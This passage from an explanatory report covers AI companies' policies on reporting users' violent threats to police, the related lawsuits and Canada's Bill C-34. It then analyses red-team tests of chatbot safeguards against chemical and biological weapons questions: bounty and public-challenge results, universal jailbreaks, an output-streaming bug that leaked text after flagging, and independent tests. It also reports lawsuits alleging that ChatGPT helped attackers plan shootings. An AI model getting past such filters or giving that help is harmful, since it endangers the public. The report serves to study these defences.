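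The defendants have also filed *forum non conveniens* motions, which ask a court to dismiss a case because another country's courts are better placed to hear it. If the motions succeed, the California court may never decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

The claim that ChatGPT helped the attacker gives the plaintiffs a way around the therapist analogy. The rule that people need not protect strangers is a much weaker defense for someone who contributed to the danger. If ChatGPT gave the attacker useful practical advice, the plaintiffs can argue that they are suing over the company's own product, and that its silence made the harm worse. The transcripts are therefore important to both sides.

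On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal every quotation from the transcripts in the court filings. OpenAI had cited the police investigation as one reason for sealing them, but Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and British Columbia opposed it. She allowed the parties to remove instructions for making weapons and references to certain third parties. The complete logs are still under negotiation.

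Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Another party could still prove that it does, but companies cannot assume that the Act protects chatbot conversations.

A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the same question, but the argument for a duty is weaker there. A woman whose husband died in the shooting says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. The company also invokes the First Amendment, and she replies that free speech does not shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI cannot claim ignorance as easily in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its staff had discussed that user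 months before the attack.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Ministers have linked it to Tumbler Ridge, but the part on chatbots contains no duty to tell the police about a threat.

Section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would also have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is staffed by people and available at that moment. The threat need not be imminent or name a victim, but the user must express an intention, so a violent story with no stated plan might not count.

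Under section 58, each company would have to give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, a plan describing the criteria, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify the police, so a company could comply by reporting that it has none. A company that does notify the police would have to disclose how many times it did so, which forces it contacted and in what circumstances. It would publish most of the plan but leave out the circumstances of individual notifications and anything that could prejudice an investigation.

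The bill would have changed little about the decision in June 2025, since OpenAI could still have banned the account without reporting it. OpenAI says ChatGPT recommended help more than 500 times. The bill might have required ChatGPT to go further by interrupting the conversation and sending the user to a crisis service. The main gain would be letting outsiders compare companies' criteria and referral counts, which would address part of the complaint about accountability without forcing anyone to make a report.

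The government could try to add a reporting duty later under Section 52, which lets it make regulations on how chatbots must handle users who express an intention to harm someone. The wording is broad enough to attempt this, but it does not mention the police, and a company might challenge the duty. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) quotes Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of an AI safety group, who thinks the bill's value will depend on how well the government writes and carries out such regulations.

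Other critics think the bill already goes too far. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article, warns about companies becoming intermediaries between users and the police. It argues that unclear obligations, with penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue, give companies a strong reason to be overcautious. This overstates the reporting rules, since a company that never called the police would break no rule in the chatbot sections. Publishing referral counts could still put pressure on companies, because one with very few referrals would look bad after an attack. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, notes that the bill would not require companies to search for harmful content.

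By early December, the bill had reached the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) points out that the government has a majority and can decide which amendments pass. Most of the debate has been about age limits and the definition of hate speech. The new regulator should take about 18 months to set up, so it may not be ready until late 2028 even if the bill passes in spring 2027.

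### Choosing a threshold

British Columbia's request to the federal government goes further than Bill C-34. In February, Eby asked for a national standard with a minimum threshold for reporting, though he did not specify the threshold. His attorney general offered to help draft the standard. In June she welcomed the bill but said it had shortfalls, according to the Canadian Press headline *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

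| Proposal or claim | What it would mean for a company | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34 | Interrupt the chat and direct the user to a crisis service; disclose any criteria and counts for police reports | User expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure | In committee |
| British Columbia's national standard | Tell the police | A national minimum, not yet specified | Request to the federal government |
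| Tumbler Ridge lawsuits | Pay damages for failing to tell the police, and for ChatGPT's alleged help | Reasonable care, as a court judges it afterwards | Motions to dismiss pending |
| Florida State University lawsuit | Pay damages for ChatGPT's alleged help and for failing to warn | Reasonable care, as a court judges it afterwards | OpenAI seeks dismissal; the widow opposes it |

"Imminent" is the hardest word to define in such a standard. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI banned the account, so a law that copied the company's old threshold might not have required a report. OpenAI now says it would report the same account under a test that still includes the word, which suggests that "imminent" can be read broadly. A company might accept that flexibility in its own policy, but it is a poor basis for a fine because a company could not tell in advance which cases it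 had to report.

Lawmakers could drop the word. The disclosure rules in Bill C-34 already contain a possible replacement: "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. If an amendment turned this into a duty to report, companies would have to report on suspicion, however distant the attack. This would probably have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, if the investigators found a credible threat. It would also cover many people whose words are alarming but who will never hurt anyone. A company that faced fines only for missed threats would have a strong incentive to report all of these people.

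The law would also have to specify how much a company must know before the duty begins. If the duty begins only once an employee has read the conversation, a company can limit its liability by having employees read fewer conversations. If it begins when software flags the conversation, the police will receive many flags that no one has checked. A legislature could require companies to review their most serious flags, but in the United States, requiring a company to search for threats could make it a government agent under the Fourth Amendment.

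A narrower duty avoids some of these problems. It could apply only when trained reviewers have read a conversation and concluded in writing that the user poses a credible threat to real people, whether or not an attack seems imminent. Managers could not then overrule the reviewers because of publicity. Companies could still evade the duty by discouraging reviewers from writing that conclusion down, so the regulator would need to inspect a sample of the cases that companies decided not to report.

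## The case for reporting rarely

Opponents of a duty to report threats want different things. OpenAI and Anthropic scan conversations and decide for themselves which cases to refer to the police. Defenders of this arrangement want companies to keep making that decision and to keep the threshold for reporting high. Civil-liberties critics object to the scanning itself, even if a company reports almost nobody. They want companies to hand over conversations only under a court order or when someone's life is plainly in danger.

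### The disclosure of August 2025

Many ChatGPT users first learned from a long blog post about users in mental distress that OpenAI might report them to law enforcement. The post described the earlier version of OpenAI's threshold for making these reports.

Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected the reactions. Many people argued that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about defence lawyers, who often write about crimes and owe their clients confidentiality. Altman had recently said that conversations with ChatGPT should be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Angry social media posts do not show what most users thought, but Hardwick's concern is valid regardless of how many people shared it.

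OpenAI treated suicide differently. At that time it did not refer users to law enforcement for talking about harming themselves, citing the private nature of ChatGPT conversations. It therefore accepted that privacy could sometimes outweigh a chance to save a life.

Critics of the policy predicted that public and government pressure would widen it. Within a month, OpenAI made a narrow change that was easy to defend. Altman announced in September 2025 that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, thought that people who blamed and sued OpenAI over what unwell users did had brought the monitoring on themselves, because the company would predictably respond by watching those users more closely.

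### Why companies keep the threshold high

Most people who write about violence are not planning any. Novelists describe murders, teenagers say they will kill their brothers, and people who have lost a job or a partner imagine revenge they will never take. If nearly all alarming messages come from harmless people, reporting at a low threshold will mostly send police to them.

Police visits can do damage. Al-Sibai mentions a man whom police killed earlier in 2025 after he became delusional while using a chatbot. His father had called the police, so the case shows the danger of a visit but provides little evidence about companies' judgement. Even a calm visit can frighten a family or lead someone in distress never to confide in anyone again.

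A simple model shows how high the threshold should be. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person would carry out an attack, *s* the chance that a police visit would stop it, B the harm of the attack and C the harm of visiting someone harmless. A report does more good than harm if

p × s × B > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken visit, and a visit stops one attack in five. Reporting is worthwhile if *p*, the share of flagged people who would attack, is above about 1 in 200. Visits do about 50 times as much harm as they prevent if *p* is 1 in 10,000, but they prevent about four times as much harm as they do if it is 1 in 50.

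These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the harm of a visit cannot by itself justify a very high threshold. A company that required 50 per cent certainty before reporting a possible mass shooting would have to believe that visiting a harmless person does as much harm as visiting an attacker prevents. The case for rare reporting is stronger if real attackers are a tiny share of the people flagged, or if reports do harm that the formula leaves out, such as making other users afraid to ask for help.

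Companies have separate reasons for wanting discretion over when to report. No fixed list of signs will cover every case, and a company can revise its own criteria faster than a legislature can amend a law. A would-be attacker might also learn from detailed public criteria which words to avoid. That is a reason to keep the details private, but not the general threshold, which OpenAI has published.

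### The objection to scanning at all

Civil-liberties critics argue that scanning conversations does harm even if the company never calls the police. People use chatbots to think through ideas they may reject, and to write about their health, their marriages and their worst moods. Police normally need a reason to suspect someone before they can read such material, but a company that scans conversations reads everyone's messages to find out whom to suspect. The Fourth Amendment does not usually restrict searches that a private company carries out on its own initiative, and critics see this as a gap in the law rather than a justification for scanning.

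Critics also object that nobody elected the people who make these decisions. One critic, quoted by the Florida radio station WDBO, says that AI companies make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. A company reviewer can refer a user to the police after persuading only colleagues, without the judge's approval that an officer needs for a warrant.

Some people also fear that a system built to find threats will later be used to look for other things. After OpenAI's disclosure, the AI developer Charles McGuinness recalled Edward Snowden's revelations about technology companies' cooperation with US surveillance. A commentary published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, warned of a permanent "back door" into chat logs for the police, citing a court order that made OpenAI save all chats for a copyright lawsuit. The court lifted most of that order later in 2025, so it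 did not lead to a back door. It would still be technically easy for OpenAI to search stored chats for drug or immigration offences if a government could force it to.

The critics' two exceptions, a court order and a true emergency, leave a large gap. Police can seek a warrant only if they already suspect someone, and a company that does not scan will seldom learn of an emergency unless a relative or a police officer tells it. Critics therefore have to accept that some people will describe an attack in advance without anyone noticing. They can reply that society already accepts this for phone calls and paper diaries. The comparison is weaker when the chatbot gives practical help, which a diary cannot do.

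Critics of reporting could still accept some filters. Software can block a question about nerve agents without storing it or showing it to an employee. This would prevent some harm with much less intrusion than reporting, but it would do nothing about a user who announces a shooting and asks for no help.

### The Florida arrest

The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported in September 2026 had sent her messages only to Claude. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes the arrest report. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, she allegedly wrote that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right then. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that it was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day.

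Also citing the arrest report, Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*, adds that Anthropic's system monitors for key phrases as well as threatening content, and that the messages went to human reviewers because of their severity. Deputies detained her at home without incident. They came from the sheriff's office she had allegedly threatened, and one of its intelligence detectives took over the case. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled her conversation.

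The woman faces a charge under a Florida law on written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. No outcome appears to have been reported.

This case is a poor example of a company reporting too readily. The messages named a target, announced an immediate attack and then mentioned a new gun. Nearly 20 hours passed between the two messages without an attack, so the first may have been only an outburst, but the second gave reviewers a new reason to worry. The messages would probably also have met OpenAI's "imminent and credible" test.

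The Florida law behind the criminal charge covers threats sent in a way that allows another person to see them. The woman reportedly treated Claude like a diary, and someone who writes a threat in a private paper diary has not sent it to anyone. Prosecutors could argue that messages to Claude are different because Anthropic's staff can read them. If a court agreed, the monitoring that uncovered the alleged offence would also be part of what made the messages criminal.

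A person can reasonably support reporting the woman but oppose charging her. Deputies could have checked on her, asked about the gun and looked for medical help without prosecuting her. Anthropic could not choose between these outcomes once it had reported her, so a company that wants only a welfare check has to consider that its report could lead to a prison sentence.

### When the company is the target

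Most of Anthropic's other publicly known referrals over violence concern threats to Anthropic itself. Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which draws on police records obtained by the San Francisco Standard, counts at least nine reports to San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to Anthropic's executives and employees. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or customer support. In all five cases, Anthropic gave the police details that identified the user, such as a name, phone number or billing address, even when its security staff doubted the threat.

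The table lists three of those cases and a later one in South Korea, described in *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Alleged threat | Anthropic's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol | Found a history of violent crime and thought the threat credible | He kept his account and later said Anthropic was right to report him |
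| 29 July | A user said they would bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon | Reported it the next day, though the analyst did not think it credible | Unclear whether police arrested anyone |
| August | A man wrote that he had bought a rifle and had chief executive Dario Amodei "in his sights" | Reported it to have the incident documented; the employee who spoke to police did not fear for his own safety | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
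| 24 November | A man in South Korea, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up the headquarters | Told the FBI immediately | Police found no explosives and saw no danger, but are reviewing possible charges |

The threat to Amodei shows how awkward Anthropic's position can be. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the man wrote his messages on a Friday afternoon and that Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. It also banned his account. A spokesperson said the safeguards had worked as intended, and the man said he had been joking. More than three days is a long time to wait in an emergency, but Anthropic's staff may not have read the messages until shortly before they called the police. In that case, the delay was in finding the threat.

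Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing in The American Prospect, adds that Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing an internal policy. He objects that the company reported a man for his words and then withheld the evidence. The refusal gave the man some protection, because the police would have needed legal process to read his conversation. But it also left officers with only the company's description of a threat against its own chief executive. Anthropic told them that the man intended to kill its employees, and they could not check whether his messages read like a joke.

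Any employer would tell the police about a death threat, and its staff deserve protection whether the threat comes by letter or through a chatbot. People in the industry also face real danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sam Altman's home was attacked in April and that police then arrested a suspect at OpenAI's headquarters. A few days after the August messages about Amodei, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed.

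Even so, a company that reports a threat against itself is both the alleged victim and the judge of whether the threat is credible. Staff may set a lower threshold for threats against colleagues than for threats against strangers. The July case is consistent with this, since a rule that required a credible threat would have excluded it. But Anthropic may instead have a low threshold for all threats, in which case it would also report an equally doubtful threat against a school. The San Francisco records don't show which explanation is right, because they cover only threats against the company.

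Boguslaw also worries for political critics. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process", and that it was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported. One of its job advertisements lists activism among the threats an intelligence specialist will investigate. Boguslaw gives no example of Anthropic searching an activist's chats. But the company could combine what its security team knows about a critic with what that person has told Claude, and outsiders could not easily find out.

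Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest by giving these decisions to reviewers who don't work for its security team, and by applying the same threshold to every target. It could also publish a separate count of its reports about threats against Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's terms allow

Anthropic has published two relevant statements that set different standards. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets it share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm need not be imminent, and damage to a building could be enough.

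Anthropic's written policies give users more protection when the police ask for their data than when an Anthropic employee decides to contact the police. When a government asks for a user's data, Anthropic requires valid legal process unless it believes that an emergency may cause "imminent physical harm or death" and that disclosing the data immediately may avert it.

Both statements describe when Anthropic *may* disclose data, but unlike the referral threshold OpenAI publishes, they do not specify how likely the harm has to be before Anthropic does so. Brinsa, a consultant who does not think Anthropic should have stayed silent in the August or Florida cases, complains that its policies also do not specify who makes the decision, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that reviewers read but do not report.

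Anthropic publishes reports twice a year on government requests for data, including emergency requests, but these do not show how often it contacts the police on its own initiative.

### Mistaken and malicious reports

In the cases above, the users who spoke publicly or to the police did not deny writing the messages. If they disputed anything, it was whether they meant them. The man in South Korea told officers he had been angry and was "just swearing at it as a joke". New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a raid on his home, while Moon describes a visit with a tactical unit on standby. Either is a serious consequence for losing one's temper with a chatbot, though police could not have known he had no explosives until they checked.

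A scan can also lead a company to report someone who has done nothing wrong. In 2022, Kashmir Hill wrote in the New York Times about a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted pictures for a doctor. His phone backed the photos up to Google, whose software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google closed his account and reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for his data. The investigator concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. He lost his phone number and years of emails and photos.

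Google had a legal duty to report apparent abuse material, unlike a company that reads a violent chat, but the same kind of mistake can happen with text. The software correctly detected a naked child but did not detect why the photograph was taken. In the same way, a classifier can detect a description of a shooting without detecting that it belongs to a novel.

Someone could also cause a false report on purpose. *Swatting* means making a false report so that armed police go to another person's home. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, killed a man at his front door after a hoax caller reported a shooting and hostage-taking at his address. Al-Sibai suggested that swatters could pose as someone else and make violent threats to ChatGPT. No confirmed case of this appears to be public.

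A report can implicate the wrong person because a company usually knows which account sent a message but not who typed it. The account may carry a false name, or a thief may have taken it over. A hoax that reaches the police through an AI company could also seem more believable than an anonymous phone call, because trained staff have reviewed it and can supply account records. However, the review process gives the company and the police time to check whether the account's history, payment details and login locations fit the suspect. A company that skipped these checks because a threat seemed urgent would lose much of that protection.

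### The reply from people who want more reporting

Supporters of more reporting can accept that most violent talk is harmless and still deny that a company should decide which threats are serious. A man's later claim that he was joking is weak evidence, because he would probably say the same if he had meant the threat. The police can investigate further, while a company reviewer has only the chat. Supporters can also point out that in the publicly known police visits, the woman in Florida and the man in South Korea were unhurt, whereas eight people died at Tumbler Ridge after OpenAI had closed the attacker's account without telling the police.

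That comparison omits unreported visits, and a few peaceful visits do not prove that hundreds more would be safe. But the objection to armed police is mainly about who responds. A company could send less urgent cases to a mental health crisis team, if one existed and would accept them, and call the police only for threats that involve a weapon or a named target.

Supporters of reporting also answer the privacy argument. They argue that once an employee has read a credible threat, the user has already lost their privacy, and keeping quiet does not restore it but only prevents the person at risk from benefiting. Civil-liberties critics can reply that this loss of privacy is why the employee should not have been reading the conversation, and that a police visit is far more intrusive than an employee glancing at it. Their reply is consistent, but it requires companies to give up human review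 of threats altogether. A company that scans and reviews conversations for its own purposes cannot use it to justify not reporting.

The need for reports may also be growing. Mother Jones interviewed several mental health and law enforcement leaders who work in behavioural threat assessment, which involves identifying people who may be moving towards violence and intervening before they act. They said that high-risk cases involving chatbots were becoming more common out of public view, although only a few attacks had happened. This is the impression of people who see the most worrying cases, and some increase is likely because more people use chatbots. But they also see cases that end without an attack, which rarely make the news, so the number of known attacks may understate how often someone had good reason to intervene.

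## How well filters resist determined users

A filter that stops careless users may do little against someone willing to spend weeks looking for a way past it. Companies measure how well their filters resist such users by paying people to attack them. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, all about its own product, and government and nonprofit testers have since published some independent results.

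### The 2025 bounty

Anthropic ran its first large test with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. Sharma and colleagues report that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, including academics, professional testers and motivated newcomers. Over two months, participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the ten questions it got the model to answer.

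To grade the answers, software listed the key facts that a model without safeguards gave in reply to each question, then counted how many the tester had obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from the model without safeguards.

About 183 testers were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the filter blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours per active person. The 90 per cent interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which is why Anthropic usually cites "over 3,000". The estimate may be too high because Sharma and colleagues calibrated it using the testers' own reports.

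The testers submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports.

This result depends partly on the choice of questions. Testers got an answer to the hardest one in only four reports and to the easiest in more than 30, so they might have found a universal jailbreak if all ten questions had been easy. The grading probably overstated the testers' success, because long answers could score points without being very useful. Anthropic also described the system's design to the testers and let them resubmit after telling them which answers had passed. But it paid out only $95,000 in total, and a well-funded group might try much harder.

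The testers attacked the early prototype, which had a 44 per cent refusal rate. The bounty therefore shows only that a filter can withstand thousands of hours of attack if it also blocks many harmless requests.

One report at first seemed to describe a jailbreak that got every question answered. Anthropic then found a bug in its software, which had kept sending text to the user for up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the output classifier had flagged it. Anthropic didn't count this as a universal jailbreak because the classifier had worked, but it would make no difference to a real attacker which part of the system had failed. Cunningham and colleagues also found software bugs that acted as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

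### Testing the usable version

Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts against several versions of the system to compare the prototype with a less restrictive filter. With Claude's safety training alone, 14 per cent of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5 per cent. An improved filter that blocked only about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic did better still.

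This last comparison makes the improved filter look stronger than it is, because the people who wrote the prompts were looking for weaknesses in a different filter. Most of the prompts were also poor attacks. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16 per cent of them.

Sharma and colleagues tested their narrower chemical-weapons filter with stronger attacks. Software generated thousands of jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions and discarded any that failed against a model without safeguards. The test set used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. Claude refused 14 per cent of the attempts without the classifiers and over 95 per cent with them, and no single technique got it to answer all ten questions.

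Anthropic puts the remaining success rate at 4.4 per cent. A persistent user has better odds than that, because they need only one attempt to work. If someone made 50 attempts at one question, each with an independent 4.4 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.956⁵⁰ ≈ 0.89

Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that detects one version of a technique will often detect the next. Fifty blocked messages about nerve agents should also draw attention to the account. But an average over prepared attacks is a poor guide to how well a filter resists a person who studies each refusal and changes approach, so tests with human attackers are still needed.

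### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 people who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another's borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the participant had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but neither used a single method that met the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

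Anthropic announced the prizes, including $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, only on the third day of the public challenge, and someone found one within five days of that announcement. This result is much less reassuring than the bug bounty's. Anthropic's 2026 summary attributes the universal jailbreak to the bug bounty, but its 2025 announcement attributes it to the public challenge.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned almost immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers against a successful attack.

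The grader also made errors. It refused to grade about 1 per cent of all submissions, and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that running the grader again would have changed the result for 0.26 per cent of all submissions, and it regraded the work of two people who had stopped one level short. These errors were too small to change the overall findings.

### Comparing four filters

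Cunningham and colleagues later ran similar campaigns against four filter designs, from the old pair of classifiers to the system with a linear probe. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. The team counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

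The table gives their counts and a 95 per cent interval for each failure rate, calculated from those counts.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
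| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rates are lower for newer designs, but they are based on very few failures. The intervals treat failures as rare, independent events, whose count follows a *Poisson distribution*. If the true average number of failures in a campaign of this size is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^(−λ).

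Testers found one failure in the final system. The lower end of the interval is the λ at which one or more failures would turn up only 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025

The upper end is the λ at which testers would find one or none only 2.5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing both by 198 gives about 0.0001 to 0.028 failures per thousand attempts. The same method gives 6.9 to 22.2 failures for the old pair of classifiers, or 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand. The ranges overlap between 0.010 and 0.028, so both systems could have the same true rate.

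Two systems can differ even if their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare them directly. Testers found 14 failures in the oldest and newest systems combined, and about 22 per cent of their attempts on these two systems were on the newest. If the two were equally strong, each failure would have had a 22 per cent chance of being in the newest, and the chance of finding at most one of the 14 there would be about 15 per cent. This is weak evidence that the newest system is better than the oldest, and there is even less basis for ranking it above the other two.

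The evidence is somewhat stronger if we group the three newer systems, since they all read the question and answer as a single exchange. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If there were no real difference, a result at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5 per cent of the time. However, this grouping was chosen after the results were known, so the 4.5 per cent figure overstates the strength of the evidence.

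The campaigns also differed in ways that no calculation can correct. The filters guarded three different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000 and showed testers the old questions and how it graded them. Better-informed and better-paid testers should find more failures, so the newer systems may have improved by more than the table shows. The new questions could have shifted the results in either direction. If one skilled tester found several related failures, those failures are not independent and the true intervals are wider.

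Cunningham and colleagues also measured how long failures took to find. The only one found in the final system took 30 hours, which they note is longer than the fastest discovery in each of the other systems. But the fastest of 13 searches will usually be shorter than a single search, even when every search is equally hard.

### Universal jailbreaks in the later tests

Testers found four attacks that got past the old pair of classifiers and drew answers to every question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. By their own estimate, these attacks took an average of 27 hours. The testers found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on the final system in about 1,736 hours.

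No bounty participant found an attack that made a model guarded by the two-classifier cascade answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system with "substantial effort and automated tools".

All the bounties measured what a certain group of people achieved for a certain amount of money, and according to that footnote, a more skilled group did better against one of the same systems. The clean result for the final system may also reflect who was trying to break it. The result is still useful to Anthropic, because far more people have the skills of a typical bounty participant than those of the best professional testers.

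### What the attacker gets

A jailbreak that gets past a filter can still leave the model less able to reason about the subject, because the user may have to make it work in an awkward way. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4 with multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The model normally got 74.2 per cent right, but it got 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another.

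The loss is larger than it looks, because each question has four options and a model that knew nothing would still get about 25 per cent. Suppose the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its expected score is

k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

A score of 74.2 per cent then implies that the model knows about 66 per cent of the answers, while 49 per cent implies 32 per cent and 32.3 per cent implies only about 10 per cent. An amateur who can't tell which answers are guesses would run into serious trouble well before finishing a long project.

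However, the experiment covered only two attacks, and one reduced the model's ability much less than the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find others that preserve more of it. Models are also improving, so a future model that loses half its ability under attack may still be capable enough to help someone cause harm.

### Independent tests

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute has worked with leading companies to attack their safeguards and found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so jailbreaking does not always cause the loss of ability that Anthropic measured.

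This does not directly contradict the results of Anthropic's bounties, because the two used different standards and different testers. The Institute calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of harmful requests, while Anthropic required a detailed answer to every question on a fixed list. The Institute's testers are specialists, and its report covers models released up to October 2025, before Anthropic had finished its probe-based system.

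The Institute's most useful measure is how much expert time an attack takes. For one leading model, a tester needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that worked for biological misuse requests. For another, released six months later, a tester had to invent a new method and needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

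Seven hours is still less than one working day, so it would barely slow a group that can hire a suitable expert. The stronger filter matters more against someone without such skills, who can copy a published method in minutes but may never manage to invent one. It therefore does most to stop the people who also depend most on the model for their science.

The comparison involves only two models, and the Institute does not name them. It shows that a well-defended model can be much harder to attack than a poorly defended one, but not that the whole industry became 40 times safer in six months. According to the same report, some very recent models were vulnerable to simple, widely available jailbreaks, and some answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

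More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The Institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute thinks the strength of the safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company has put into them.

Expert hours may become a less useful measure of a filter's strength as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. If such tools spread, an attack that once took a skilled person a day might require only computing time and money.

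*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions in July 2026. It estimated the cost at less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

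All four tests followed the same procedure, which makes this a fairer comparison than Anthropic's series of campaigns. "Held" means only that the testers did not break the model within their test, and all four companies have since released newer models or may have strengthened their filters. But the large difference in cost weakens the case for strong filters, because an attacker can choose any model that is capable enough. Anthropic's filter achieves much less if a competitor's model gives similar help for $300. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of safeguards that at least one developer already uses, so other developers would find it hard to argue that the standard is impractical.

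Filters can also hide weaknesses in the underlying model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, began an independent assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test.

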